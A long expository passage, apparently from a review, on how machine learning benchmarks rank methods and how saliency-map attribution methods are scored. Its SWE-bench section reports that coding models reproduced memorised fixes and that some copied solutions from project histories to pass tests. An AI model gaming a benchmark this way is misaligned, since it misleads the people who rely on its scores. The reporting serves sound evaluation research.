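Recht and colleagues tried to copy ImageNet, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of the same size that was as unlike ImageNet as they could make it. When they trained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by a similar amount. This is the best evidence for extrapolation, since it suggests that the field was learning more than how to classify ImageNet's own pictures.

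However, a design's performance on ImageNet does not always predict its performance on other datasets. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) describes a broader experiment with 500 randomly sampled convolutional designs, each trained from scratch on several datasets. Designs with low error on ImageNet also had low error on the Insects dataset, but they tended to do badly on the Powerline dataset.

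The two findings are compatible. *ImageNot* compares landmark designs that researchers had adopted because they were clearly better than their predecessors, whereas random designs differ in ways that may suit one dataset and not another. *ImageNot* was also built to match ImageNet's scale, while many practical datasets are much smaller. ImageNet rankings are probably a good guide to large advances in method but a poor one for choosing a variant for a specific job. *Position* (2026), an essay on how machine learning research judges its results, cites further work in which the winner often depends more on the choice of test set than on the method, and in which small gains disappear when researchers repeat the training with different random starting values.

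### Wrong labels and right answers for the wrong reasons

ImageNet's labels also contain errors, and these matter more as classifiers improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) introduced a new set of labels for the validation images, called ReaL. Several networks agreed with ReaL more often than the original labels did. Accuracy on the original labels closely tracked accuracy on ReaL among weaker networks, but less closely among stronger ones. At that level, a correct answer can be marked wrong, and a higher score on the original labels may reflect a better match to the labellers' habits.

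Even with perfect labels, a network that recognises huskies by the snow gets full marks as long as the test huskies stand in snow. Researchers found such shortcuts by altering the pictures. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) reviews work in which Geirhos and colleagues made a stylised version of ImageNet in 2019 to reduce networks' reliance on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur rather than the animal's outline. Another group added a transparent watermark to the validation pictures and showed that networks had been relying on watermarks. Others separated objects from their backgrounds and found that networks also tended to use the background.

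The shortcuts did not show up in the competition results because they worked as well on the test pictures as in training. They would not show up on a new test set from the same source either. To find one, researchers had to suspect a particular shortcut and build pictures in which it would fail.

### General ability and a narrower field

Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure something as broad as visual understanding. Their title refers to a children's book in which Grover, a puppet from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that people made a similar claim for ImageNet. Fei-Fei Li described the project as an "attempt to map the entire world of objects", but its categories came from 12 branches of WordNet, which has nothing to do with any theory of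 vision. In one analysis of the 2011 data, 45% of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of a wedding, or even of spices.

Raji and colleagues argue that more pictures would not solve this, because the fault lies in the claim. The common task framework began with narrow jobs such as transcribing speech, where researchers could compare the test with the practical task it stood for. "Visual understanding" has no such task. Averaging over many tasks doesn't help much either, because the same score can mean different things on different tasks. They quote the researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. They would keep benchmarks but tie each one to a concrete task. For broad questions they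 recommend other methods, including analysis of individual errors and ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what each contributes.

This is a strong argument against the conceptualisation step, but a much weaker one against using ImageNet to compare methods. If the scores reflected only an arbitrary set of categories, it would be hard to explain why the methods ranked identically on *ImageNot*.

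Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue that competition on benchmarks narrowed the field into an "epistemic monoculture". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) summarises their argument that several approaches to machine learning, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to tests that reward accuracy alone. Deep networks have an advantage on such tests because they reliably gain accuracy from more data and computing power. When only a record score leads to a prestigious publication, they write, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Raji and colleagues give a parallel from the 1960s, when chess drew AI researchers towards searching ever deeper trees of moves at the expense of other problems.

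The timing fits the history of the ImageNet challenge, where almost every entry used deep networks by 2014. It would fit equally well if the older methods were worse at these tasks, and the stable rankings suggest that many were. Competition on a benchmark also does not always protect the established method, since deep networks had just displaced hand-designed features on ImageNet. Koch and Peterson's point is stronger for qualities that accuracy does not measure, because a method that was slightly less accurate but much easier to understand could not win.

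### Hardt's defence of rankings

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt (2025) tries to explain why benchmarks worked despite criticisms that include narrow research goals, overfitting and poor transfer to the real world. He also cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it. This would also apply to a score for explanations. Hardt answers from his research that most of these problems damage absolute scores much more than rankings. Salaudeen and Hardt contrast the stable model rankings on their dataset, ImageNot, with accuracy figures that "typically drop sharply even under small changes to a dataset".

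Label errors can lower scores without changing which classifier ranks higher. Suppose 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong at random and never match a classifier's guess. A classifier that is right about 90% of the pictures then scores 81%, and one that is right about 80% scores 72%. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an account of work by Hardt's group, reports that when annotators are unreliable, collecting just one label per picture is best for benchmarking, presumably because the same budget then covers more pictures. ImageNet's makers collected several votes on each picture, which may give more precision than a ranking needs. The group also studied benchmarks that add harder examples as models improve, a popular remedy for worn-out tests, and proved that progress on them can stall after a few rounds.

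The defence is convincing for image classifiers, where three independent efforts found that the classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on new data. It does not answer Koch and Peterson's objection, because even a perfect ranking of the entries leaves out the methods that nobody entered. It also assumes that errors in the answer key affect all competitors about equally. Two recent benchmarks for language models show what can happen when errors affect some competitors more than others.

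### A flawed answer key in 2026

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives the code as it was before a bug fix and a description of the bug, then writes its own fix. It passes if the fixed program passes tests that the model never sees. Most of these tests come from the programmers who made the original fix. Three engineers reviewed each problem before it entered the set.

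OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. The tests for 35.5% of the audited problems required details that the description did not mention. For example, one set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used another name failed. The tests for another 18.8% checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

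The faulty problems make up about 16% of the full 500, even if all the problems outside the audit were sound. In an earlier review for the research organisation Epoch AI, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated a lower error rate of 5–10% for the whole set. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives that estimate, but now also carries the label "Flawed".

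OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training, so these faults could affect the models' ranking instead of lowering every score equally. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fix or the wording of the problem for certain tasks, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning used release notes memorized in training. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and a model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score only about 84%. Near that limit, a lead of a few points could come from better programming or from having memorized more of the answers.

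The tests can also be too easy. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed fixes that had passed and would have rejected many of them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates the share at about 30%. The best models' pass rate had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken and a model passes 80% of all tasks, then at least a tenth of all tasks are broken ones that the model passes. Some of those passes don't involve cheating,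 because one of the faults OpenAI found was tests so weak that they accept an incomplete fix. Others may involve copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after it found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Copying raises the scores of only the models that do it, so it can also change the ranking.

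## Scoring feature attributions by changing the input or the model

A saliency map has no answer key to check it against, so researchers score feature attributions indirectly. They damage the parts of the input that the map marks as important, then either measure how the output changes or retrain the model on the damaged inputs. They also randomise the model's weights to see whether the map changes, and compare maps with regions that people have drawn.

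A model with only two inputs shows what these tests can miss. It outputs the larger one:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2).$$

Suppose both inputs are 1, and deleting an input means setting it to 0. If we delete only $x_1$, the output is still $\max(0,1)=1$, and the same happens if we delete only $x_2$. Deleting both lowers the output to 0. A method that scores each input by the effect of deleting it alone therefore gives both a score of 0, although together they determine the output. Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy, since a dog's muzzle and its ears may each be enough for the label "dog".

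### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, use a saliency map only as a ranking. They divide the picture into small squares and overwrite them one at a time, starting with the square that the map marks as most relevant. If $x^{(0)}$ is the original picture, $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps and $f$ is the classifier's score for its predicted label, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) after $L$ steps is

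$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over all pictures. Suppose a score starts at 1.0 and falls to 0.6 and then 0.3 in two steps. The drops are 0, 0.4 and 0.7, so the AOPC is 0.37. A worse ranking that lowers the score only to 0.9 and then 0.8 gets 0.10.

Samek and colleagues took 5,040 pictures from each of three datasets and filled up to 100 squares of 9 by 9 pixels in each picture, or 15.7% of it, with random values. They compared plain gradient maps with deconvolution, which projects activity back through the network, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. On the SUN397 dataset, ordering the squares by gradient maps did worse than ordering them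 at random.

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, split the idea into two scores. For deletion, they remove pixels in order of claimed importance and measure the area under the curve of the label's probability, so a lower score is better. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy and restore the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. They introduced both scores together with RISE, their own attribution method, which hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the label's probability high. Their results for the network ResNet-50 on ImageNet were:

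| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight the outputs of the last convolutional layer, and the sliding window covers one square of the picture at a time.

In both papers, the method that scored best came from the people who proposed the metric. The AOPC paper's five authors had all helped to develop LRP. They argue that the test did not favour LRP, because overwriting squares is unrelated to the rule LRP uses to divide up the score. That defence is harder to make for RISE, because it estimates importance by hiding parts of the picture, and the test it does well on does the same.

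*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts AOPC as a measure of faithfulness in the specific sense that it tests whether the map's ranking agrees with the model's behaviour under these particular changes. The two-input model shows how little this can reveal. The output goes 1, 1, 0 whichever input we delete first, and 0, 1, 1 whichever we insert first, so the area under the curve is always 0.75. By the standards of the table, every explanation of this model does very badly on deletion and very well on insertion. A map that gives all the credit to $x_1$ scores the same as one that splits it equally between the two inputs.

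Adding a third input, $x_3$, which has no effect on the model's output, makes the problem worse. The deletion curve is 1, 1, 1, 0 whether a map ranks the inputs $x_1, x_3, x_2$ or puts the useless $x_3$ first. Insertion distinguishes these two maps, because restoring $x_1$ first raises the output at once. But it cannot distinguish $x_1, x_3, x_2$ from the better ranking $x_1, x_2, x_3$, whereas deletion can, which is a good reason to report both scores.

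### Replacement values and damaged pictures

A program cannot remove a pixel from a picture without replacing it, because the network needs a number in every position. The replacement can be black, grey, random noise or blur, but any of these can itself affect the network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if an oval region is restored to a plain canvas, a classifier might label it "balloon". They start insertion from a blurred picture to avoid sharp edges. For deletion they use a constant value, because a good classifier can often infer the contents of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. The two scores therefore differ in what replaces a pixel, as well as in whether pixels are added or removed. Samek and colleagues chose random values because they wanted a region to count as relevant only if arbitrary new content there would lower the classifier's score.

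The choice of replacement value matters even in the two-input model. Replacing both inputs with 0.5, perhaps because that is their average in the data, lowers the output to 0.5 instead of 0. Replacing one with 2 raises the output.

Heavy damage can also make a network fail because the pictures no longer resemble its training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to about 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the pictures, and the first network failed mainly because it had not been trained on pictures like these. A deletion curve may be steep for the same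 reason, and not because the map identified the pixels the network relied on.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), to separate these two causes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the pixels that the map ranks highest, from 10% to 90% of the total, with the average colour.
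3. Train a new network from random weights on the damaged training pictures.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test pictures. The further accuracy falls, the better the map.

The first test of the procedure used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were related to the label. It deliberately used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless inputs first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as inputs were removed, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all the useless inputs, 75% of the total, had been removed.

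The full experiment used ImageNet and two smaller image datasets, one of birds and one of food. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each condition. As controls, they used a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is a simple edge detector. Neither depends on the network, so any useful method should beat both. The table shows some of the ImageNet results.

| Ranking of pixels | Accuracy, 10% removed | Accuracy, 90% removed |
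|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65% | 63.53% |
| Sobel edge filter | 72.89% | 65.94% |
| Gradient | 72.94% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.17% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.29% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 69.35% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 69.24% | 10.41% |

Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black picture to the real one and multiplies the sum by the pixel values. Both it and plain gradients did worse than random guessing, and Guided Backpropagation did worst of all with 90% of pixels removed. Guided Backpropagation was just ahead of random on ImageNet with 10% removed, so Hooker and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that all three methods did worse than random at every level of removal.

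The two successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, compute maps for 15 noisy copies of the picture. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps and then averages them, while VarGrad takes their variance. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the maps without squaring them, was no better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why squaring helped so much, although they noticed that the two successful methods tended to remove whole objects.

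Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the map was meant to explain the original network, and the retrained one may use pixels that the original ignored. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is lost when the marked pixels are removed, which depends on the dataset.

Retraining can give the same misleading result as deleting one input at a time. Suppose the earlier model, which outputs the larger of two inputs, was trained on data where the inputs are always equal, either both 0 or both 1, equally often. The label is the larger value, so it equals both inputs. If a method ranks $x_1$ first, ROAR replaces $x_1$ with its average in every example and trains a new model, which learns to copy $x_2$ and gets every label right. If the method ranks $x_2$ first, the new model copies $x_1$ and is just as accurate. Accuracy falls to 50% only when both inputs have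 been replaced.

Now suppose the two inputs vary independently, so that all four combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common. Without $x_1$, a new model can always be right when $x_2$ is 1 but only half the time when $x_2$ is 0, so its accuracy is 75%. Without either input, it can always predict 1, which is also right 75% of the time. Removing one input therefore lowers accuracy as much as removing both. $x_1$ and $x_2$ each appeared worthless before, and each now appears as important as the pair, although the original model and the input we are explaining have not changed.

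Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is gone, so they test several levels of removal, because a sudden drop would reveal such a set. They also warn that for some simple rules, such as "A or D", researchers need to recompute importance after each round of retraining. Recomputing helps when our two inputs are always equal. Once the new model has learned to copy $x_2$, deleting $x_2$ lowers the model's output from 1 to 0. This shows the importance of $x_2$ to the new model, but not to the original one.

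### Clues in the pattern of missing pixels

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out that a retrained network can also learn from the places where pixels are missing. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the task is to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with grey. The retrained network can still classify the picture from the position of the grey patch, so its accuracy stays high and ROAR gives the map a bad score.

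To see how much this matters in practice, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, which are black-and-white patterns that show which pixels a method would remove. With one method's masks, the network named the right category almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

They analyse the problem with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. If $C$ is the correct category, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the picture after removal, then

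$$\underbrace{I(x';C)}_{\text{what ROAR measures}}=\underbrace{I(C;x'\mid M)}_{\text{remaining pixels}}+\underbrace{I(C;M)}_{\text{mask}}-\underbrace{I(C;M\mid x')}_{\text{correction}}.$$

The test is supposed to measure only the contribution of the remaining pixels. The correction is the information the mask would add for someone who already had the damaged picture. When the missing pixels are all one shade of grey, the picture plainly shows the mask, so the correction is zero and the mask's full contribution stays in the score. If nobody could tell which pixels were replaced, the correction would almost cancel the mask's contribution.

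Rong and colleagues therefore fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, they solve for all the missing values together. They then add a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels from their exact averages.

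Pictures repaired in this way look normal enough that retraining makes little difference to how the attribution methods rank. When the most important pixels were removed first, the rank correlation between scores with and without retraining rose from 0.15 with grey filling to 0.84 with the new filling (1 would mean identical rankings). Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). ROAD took 33 seconds to score one attribution method, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

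The change of filling also altered which methods did well. Among the variants of Integrated Gradients, Rong and colleagues found ordinary SmoothGrad best, followed by the plain method, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues found the exact reverse on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed. The datasets and amounts of removal differ, so the filling may not explain the whole reversal. The reversal still weakens ROAR's most striking finding, that some methods seemed worse than random. Masks from a real method contain information about the category and random masks don't, so ROAR gives the random control an advantage. Some of those methods may have scored worse only because their masks revealed more about the category.

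ROAD does not solve the redundancy problem. If we delete $x_1$ from the two-input model and fill it in from its neighbour $x_2$, we get 1 again, and the output stays the same. ROAD may also favour blurry maps, a bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports in both ROAR and ROAD. An earlier ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), is consistent with this. Two methods with smooth maps scored slightly better than one with more detailed maps, and smoothing the detailed maps removed most of the difference. Smoothing a map adds no information about the network, so a metric that rewards it is partly measuring something other than faithfulness.

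### A test small enough for a laptop

The compute needed for tests that involve training still limits who can run them. *SVEA*, by Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and Plataniotis, reduced it by using a small dataset and a small network. The dataset, MNIST-1D, contains 5,000 short artificial signals. Each signal starts as one of ten 12-point patterns that loosely resemble the digits. A program pads, shifts and distorts the pattern, adds noise and reduces the result to 40 points. The network to be explained has 13,960 weights and classifies 87.7% of the test signals correctly.

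For each signal, Sattarzadeh and colleagues find the point that an attribution method marks as most important and keep a window of 12 points around it. They then train a linear classifier on these windows. A linear classifier does badly on the full signals because the patterns appear at different positions. If the attribution method finds the pattern every time, the pattern is at the same position in each window and is easier to classify. Accuracy was 66.4% with windows from RISE, 65.1% with Integrated Gradients, 61.5% with SISE and 59.0% with Grad-CAM++. The experiment takes a few minutes to run and doesn't need a graphics processor.

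A method scores well on the benchmark if it finds the digit pattern, but the pattern is a faithful explanation only if the network used it. A program could score well by locating the pattern without using the network. The ranking of methods on 40-point signals also may not hold for photographs.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues change the model and keep the picture the same. Their test with the small bird, described earlier, assumes that if a map stays the same after the network loses everything it learned, the map cannot be describing what the network learned. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's.

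In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network's accuracy on new pictures was no better than chance, since there was no pattern to learn. Guided Backpropagation maps for this network still marked most of each handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as sensible.

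The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the comparison keeps the sign of each pixel's attribution, which shows whether the pixel counts as evidence for or against the label. Adebayo and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the original map and the map from the randomised network. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of the bird was still visible.

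The outline survives because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel values. In an MNIST picture the background is 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the network does, and the digit always shows up. Even plain gradients can produce outlines without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one convolutional layer, with a three-by-three grid of weights $w$, and adds up the layer's positive outputs. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

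$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km},$$

where $l$ is the output and $a$ is 1 for a unit that is active and 0 for one that is not. In a uniform area, neighbouring pixels have the same pattern of active units, so they all get the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the weights are random.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the pictures used. It describes new tasks in which each picture contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that decided the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those for a random network. Both methods therefore pass on these pictures, and the test gives no reason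 to prefer plain gradients. When a picture contains only one object, a map that follows the network will mark much the same place as one that follows the outlines. Guided Backpropagation can evidently carry some information about the network, but its maps may still be inaccurate in detail.

A method can pass the test even if its explanation of the trained model is wrong. With weights, the two-input model becomes $\max(w_1x_1,w_2x_2)$. If training sets both weights to 1, single deletion still gives $(0,0)$ for the input $(1,1)$. If randomising the weights then gives 0.6 and 0.2, the output is 0.6. Deleting $x_1$ lowers it by 0.4 and deleting $x_2$ changes nothing, so the explanation becomes $(0.4,0)$. Single deletion passes because its explanation changed with the weights, even though the original explanation missed both of the inputs that mattered. Adebayo and colleagues present the test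 as a way to rule methods out, and it cannot rank the ones that remain.

### Comparison with human-drawn regions

Many image datasets already include boxes or outlines drawn by people around objects, and it is tempting to treat these as the correct answer for an attribution map. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest value falls inside the box around the labelled object. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE scored 87.3% on PASCAL VOC images with the VGG16 network, against 80.0% for the next best method. With ResNet-50 it scored 88.9% and came third, behind two methods that use the network's internals (90.6% and 89.2%). Other metrics measure how much the region marked by the map overlaps the region drawn by a person.

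Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, wanted something more detailed than a box. They asked ten people on Mechanical Turk to mark the areas of each picture that best explained the labelled object, and combined the answers so that areas chosen by more people count for more. The benchmark has 1,100 pictures and 400 texts, in which people marked words instead of areas. An explanation's score is its average difference from the human version. If $s_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, $m_p$ the human value and $n$ the number of pixels, the error is

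$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}|s_p-m_p|.$$

Such a score measures plausibility. Petsiuk and colleagues use the pointing game only as a supplement. They describe a classifier that labels a picture "car" partly because it shows a road. A map that marks the road is faithful, but it loses points because the road lies outside the box around the car. The evidence may even be the absence of something. Samek and colleagues point out that a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 in the strokes missing on the left, so an outline of the whole digit does not explain why a network chose 3.

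In Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark, an explanation can't get credit for marking background evidence. They trimmed every human region to the exact outline of the object to correct for unsteady hands, so the snow around a husky always has a value of 0. Suppose that in the two-input model $x_1$ is a muzzle detector, $x_2$ is a snow detector and both output 1. People would mark the muzzle, so the human version would be $(1,0)$. The error is then 0 for an explanation of $(1,0)$, 0.5 for an equal split and 1 for $(0,1)$. Yet swapping the two inputs would never change the model's output. A human-drawn region cannot show which explanation is right unless an experimenter has planted the cue and knows that the model relies on it.

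Mohseni and colleagues say that their benchmark does not measure fidelity to the model, and that they assume the explanations are already faithful. If they are, the score tests the classifier. A large error would mean that the classifier relies on parts of the picture that people consider irrelevant, which is useful to know before installing it. Without independent evidence of faithfulness, the same error could instead come from a bad attribution method.

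## Whether different metrics give the same answer

Two attribution methods can mark different pixels as important for the same network and photograph. Metrics also disagree about which method's map is better, so a user who keeps the map with the best score may end up with a different one depending on the metric.

### Methods that disagree about one output

Methods can give different answers even for the earlier model that outputs the larger of two inputs. Let $x_1=2$ and $x_2=1$, so the output is 2, and let 0 stand for a missing input.

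| Method | Credit to $x_1$ | Credit to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0 |
| Deleting one input at a time | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 |

A Shapley value is an input's average effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Adding $x_2$ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it after $x_1$ changes nothing, so its average effect is 0.5. All four calculations are correct, but only the Shapley value gives $x_2$ a nonzero score.

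Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites Krishna and colleagues for the finding that methods may give conflicting explanations of the same model and input. *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) points out that several methods can satisfy the same axioms and still explain a prediction differently. The table gives an example, in which Integrated Gradients and Shapley values assign different credits but both sets add up to the output of 2.

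Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju offered an explanation in 2022. They treat attribution methods as simple approximations of the model that differ in the neighbourhood they cover. For tiny changes around our input, the model just returns $x_1$. The linear rule "output equals $x_1$" is then exact, and it gives credits of 2 and 0. LIME instead keeps or hides whole inputs. Over the four possible combinations the model outputs 0, 2, 1 and 2, and if all four count equally, the best linear fit is

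$$0.25+1.5z_1+0.5z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 for an input that is kept and 0 for one that is hidden. This fit misses each of the four outputs by 0.25, but the rule "output equals $x_1$" misses one of them by 1, when only $x_2$ is kept. Which approximation is better depends on whether the user cares about small changes or about missing inputs.

For some questions, a whole family of methods is no help. Bilodeau and colleagues have proved impossibility theorems for feature attribution, and a model with one input is enough to show how such a limit arises. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are complete, which means that their credits add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. If there is only one input, it must get the whole difference. Now compare two models:

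$$g(x)=x,\qquad h(x)=3x-2x^2.$$

Both $g$ and $h$ output 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$, so every complete method gives the input a credit of 1 in both models. But at $x=1$ the slope of $g$ is 1 and the slope of $h$ is $-1$, so a small increase in $x$ raises the output of $g$ and lowers the output of $h$. If the two models are equally likely, someone who sees only the credit has only a 50% chance of predicting whether the output will rise or fall.

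This argument holds only if the method is complete and the range of possible models includes both $g$ and $h$. If we knew that the model was linear, the credit would answer the question. A plain gradient, which is not complete, distinguishes the two models. So does running them at $x=1.1$, where $g$ outputs 1.1 and $h$ outputs 0.88. The credit of 1 is still a correct measure of how far the output has moved from the baseline.

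### Metrics that disagree about one explanation

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* gives an example in which three published metrics each prefer a different explanation of the same output. The model has four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs 20. Removing an input means setting it to 0. The metrics are:

- Infidelity, which in this example removes each input alone and averages the squared gap between the drop in output and the input's credit. Lower is better.
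- Sufficiency, which keeps only the two inputs with the most credit and measures the drop. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness, which removes those two inputs and measures the drop. Higher is better.

| Credits for inputs 1 to 4 | Top two inputs | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
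| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The credits in the top row exactly match the effect of removing each input. For example, removing input 1 alone lowers the output by 12 points. But inputs 1 and 2 by themselves produce an output of only 1, while inputs 2 and 3 produce 7. The model isn't especially strange, because adding an input never lowers its output.

Conflicts like this also occur on real data. *Benchmark analysis of black-box local explanation methods*, by Naretto, Bodria and colleagues, compared LIME with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on three models trained on the Adult dataset. It measured fidelity, which is how often a simple stand-in model reproduces the original's decisions, and faithfulness, which is the correlation between the claimed importance of inputs and the effect of removing them. For all three models, LIME scored higher on fidelity and SHAP scored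 higher on faithfulness. For one model, LIME scored 0.98 on fidelity and SHAP 0.88, while on faithfulness LIME scored 0.03 and SHAP 0.36. The fidelity comparison probably favours LIME, because LIME fits a stand-in model as part of its method, while Naretto and colleagues had to build one from SHAP's output.

Tomsett and colleagues studied the problem more systematically in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020). They borrowed reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, where questions about the same trait should produce correlated answers. They found that metrics supposedly measuring the accuracy of saliency maps did not appear to measure the same property. According to Gevaert and colleagues' summary, the scores depended heavily on details such as whether pixels were replaced with zeros or random noise, and whether the most or least important pixels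 were replaced first.

Gevaert and colleagues extended the comparison to eight image datasets, 14 metrics (counting variants) and more than a dozen attribution methods, using 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. They calculated rank correlations between the scores from each pair of metrics and averaged them over the methods. Most correlations were low, so two metrics often disagree about which images a method has explained well.

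They were less worried than Tomsett and colleagues about how pixels are replaced. On ImageNet, deletion scores with a constant replacement value correlated at 0.87 with scores from blurring and 0.85 with scores from random noise. They conclude that different versions of one metric mostly give the same information. This conclusion holds less well for insertion, where the correlation between scores from constant values and random noise was only 0.54.

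They also tested whether each metric ranks the methods consistently from one image to the next, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between human raters:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings on every image give 1 and random rankings give 0. Most metrics were more consistent on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST than on the other datasets, while insertion was inconsistent on almost every dataset. Consistency is necessary for a useful ranking but doesn't make the ranking right. A metric that gave high scores to maps resembling an edge detector's output could be very consistent and still measure the wrong thing.

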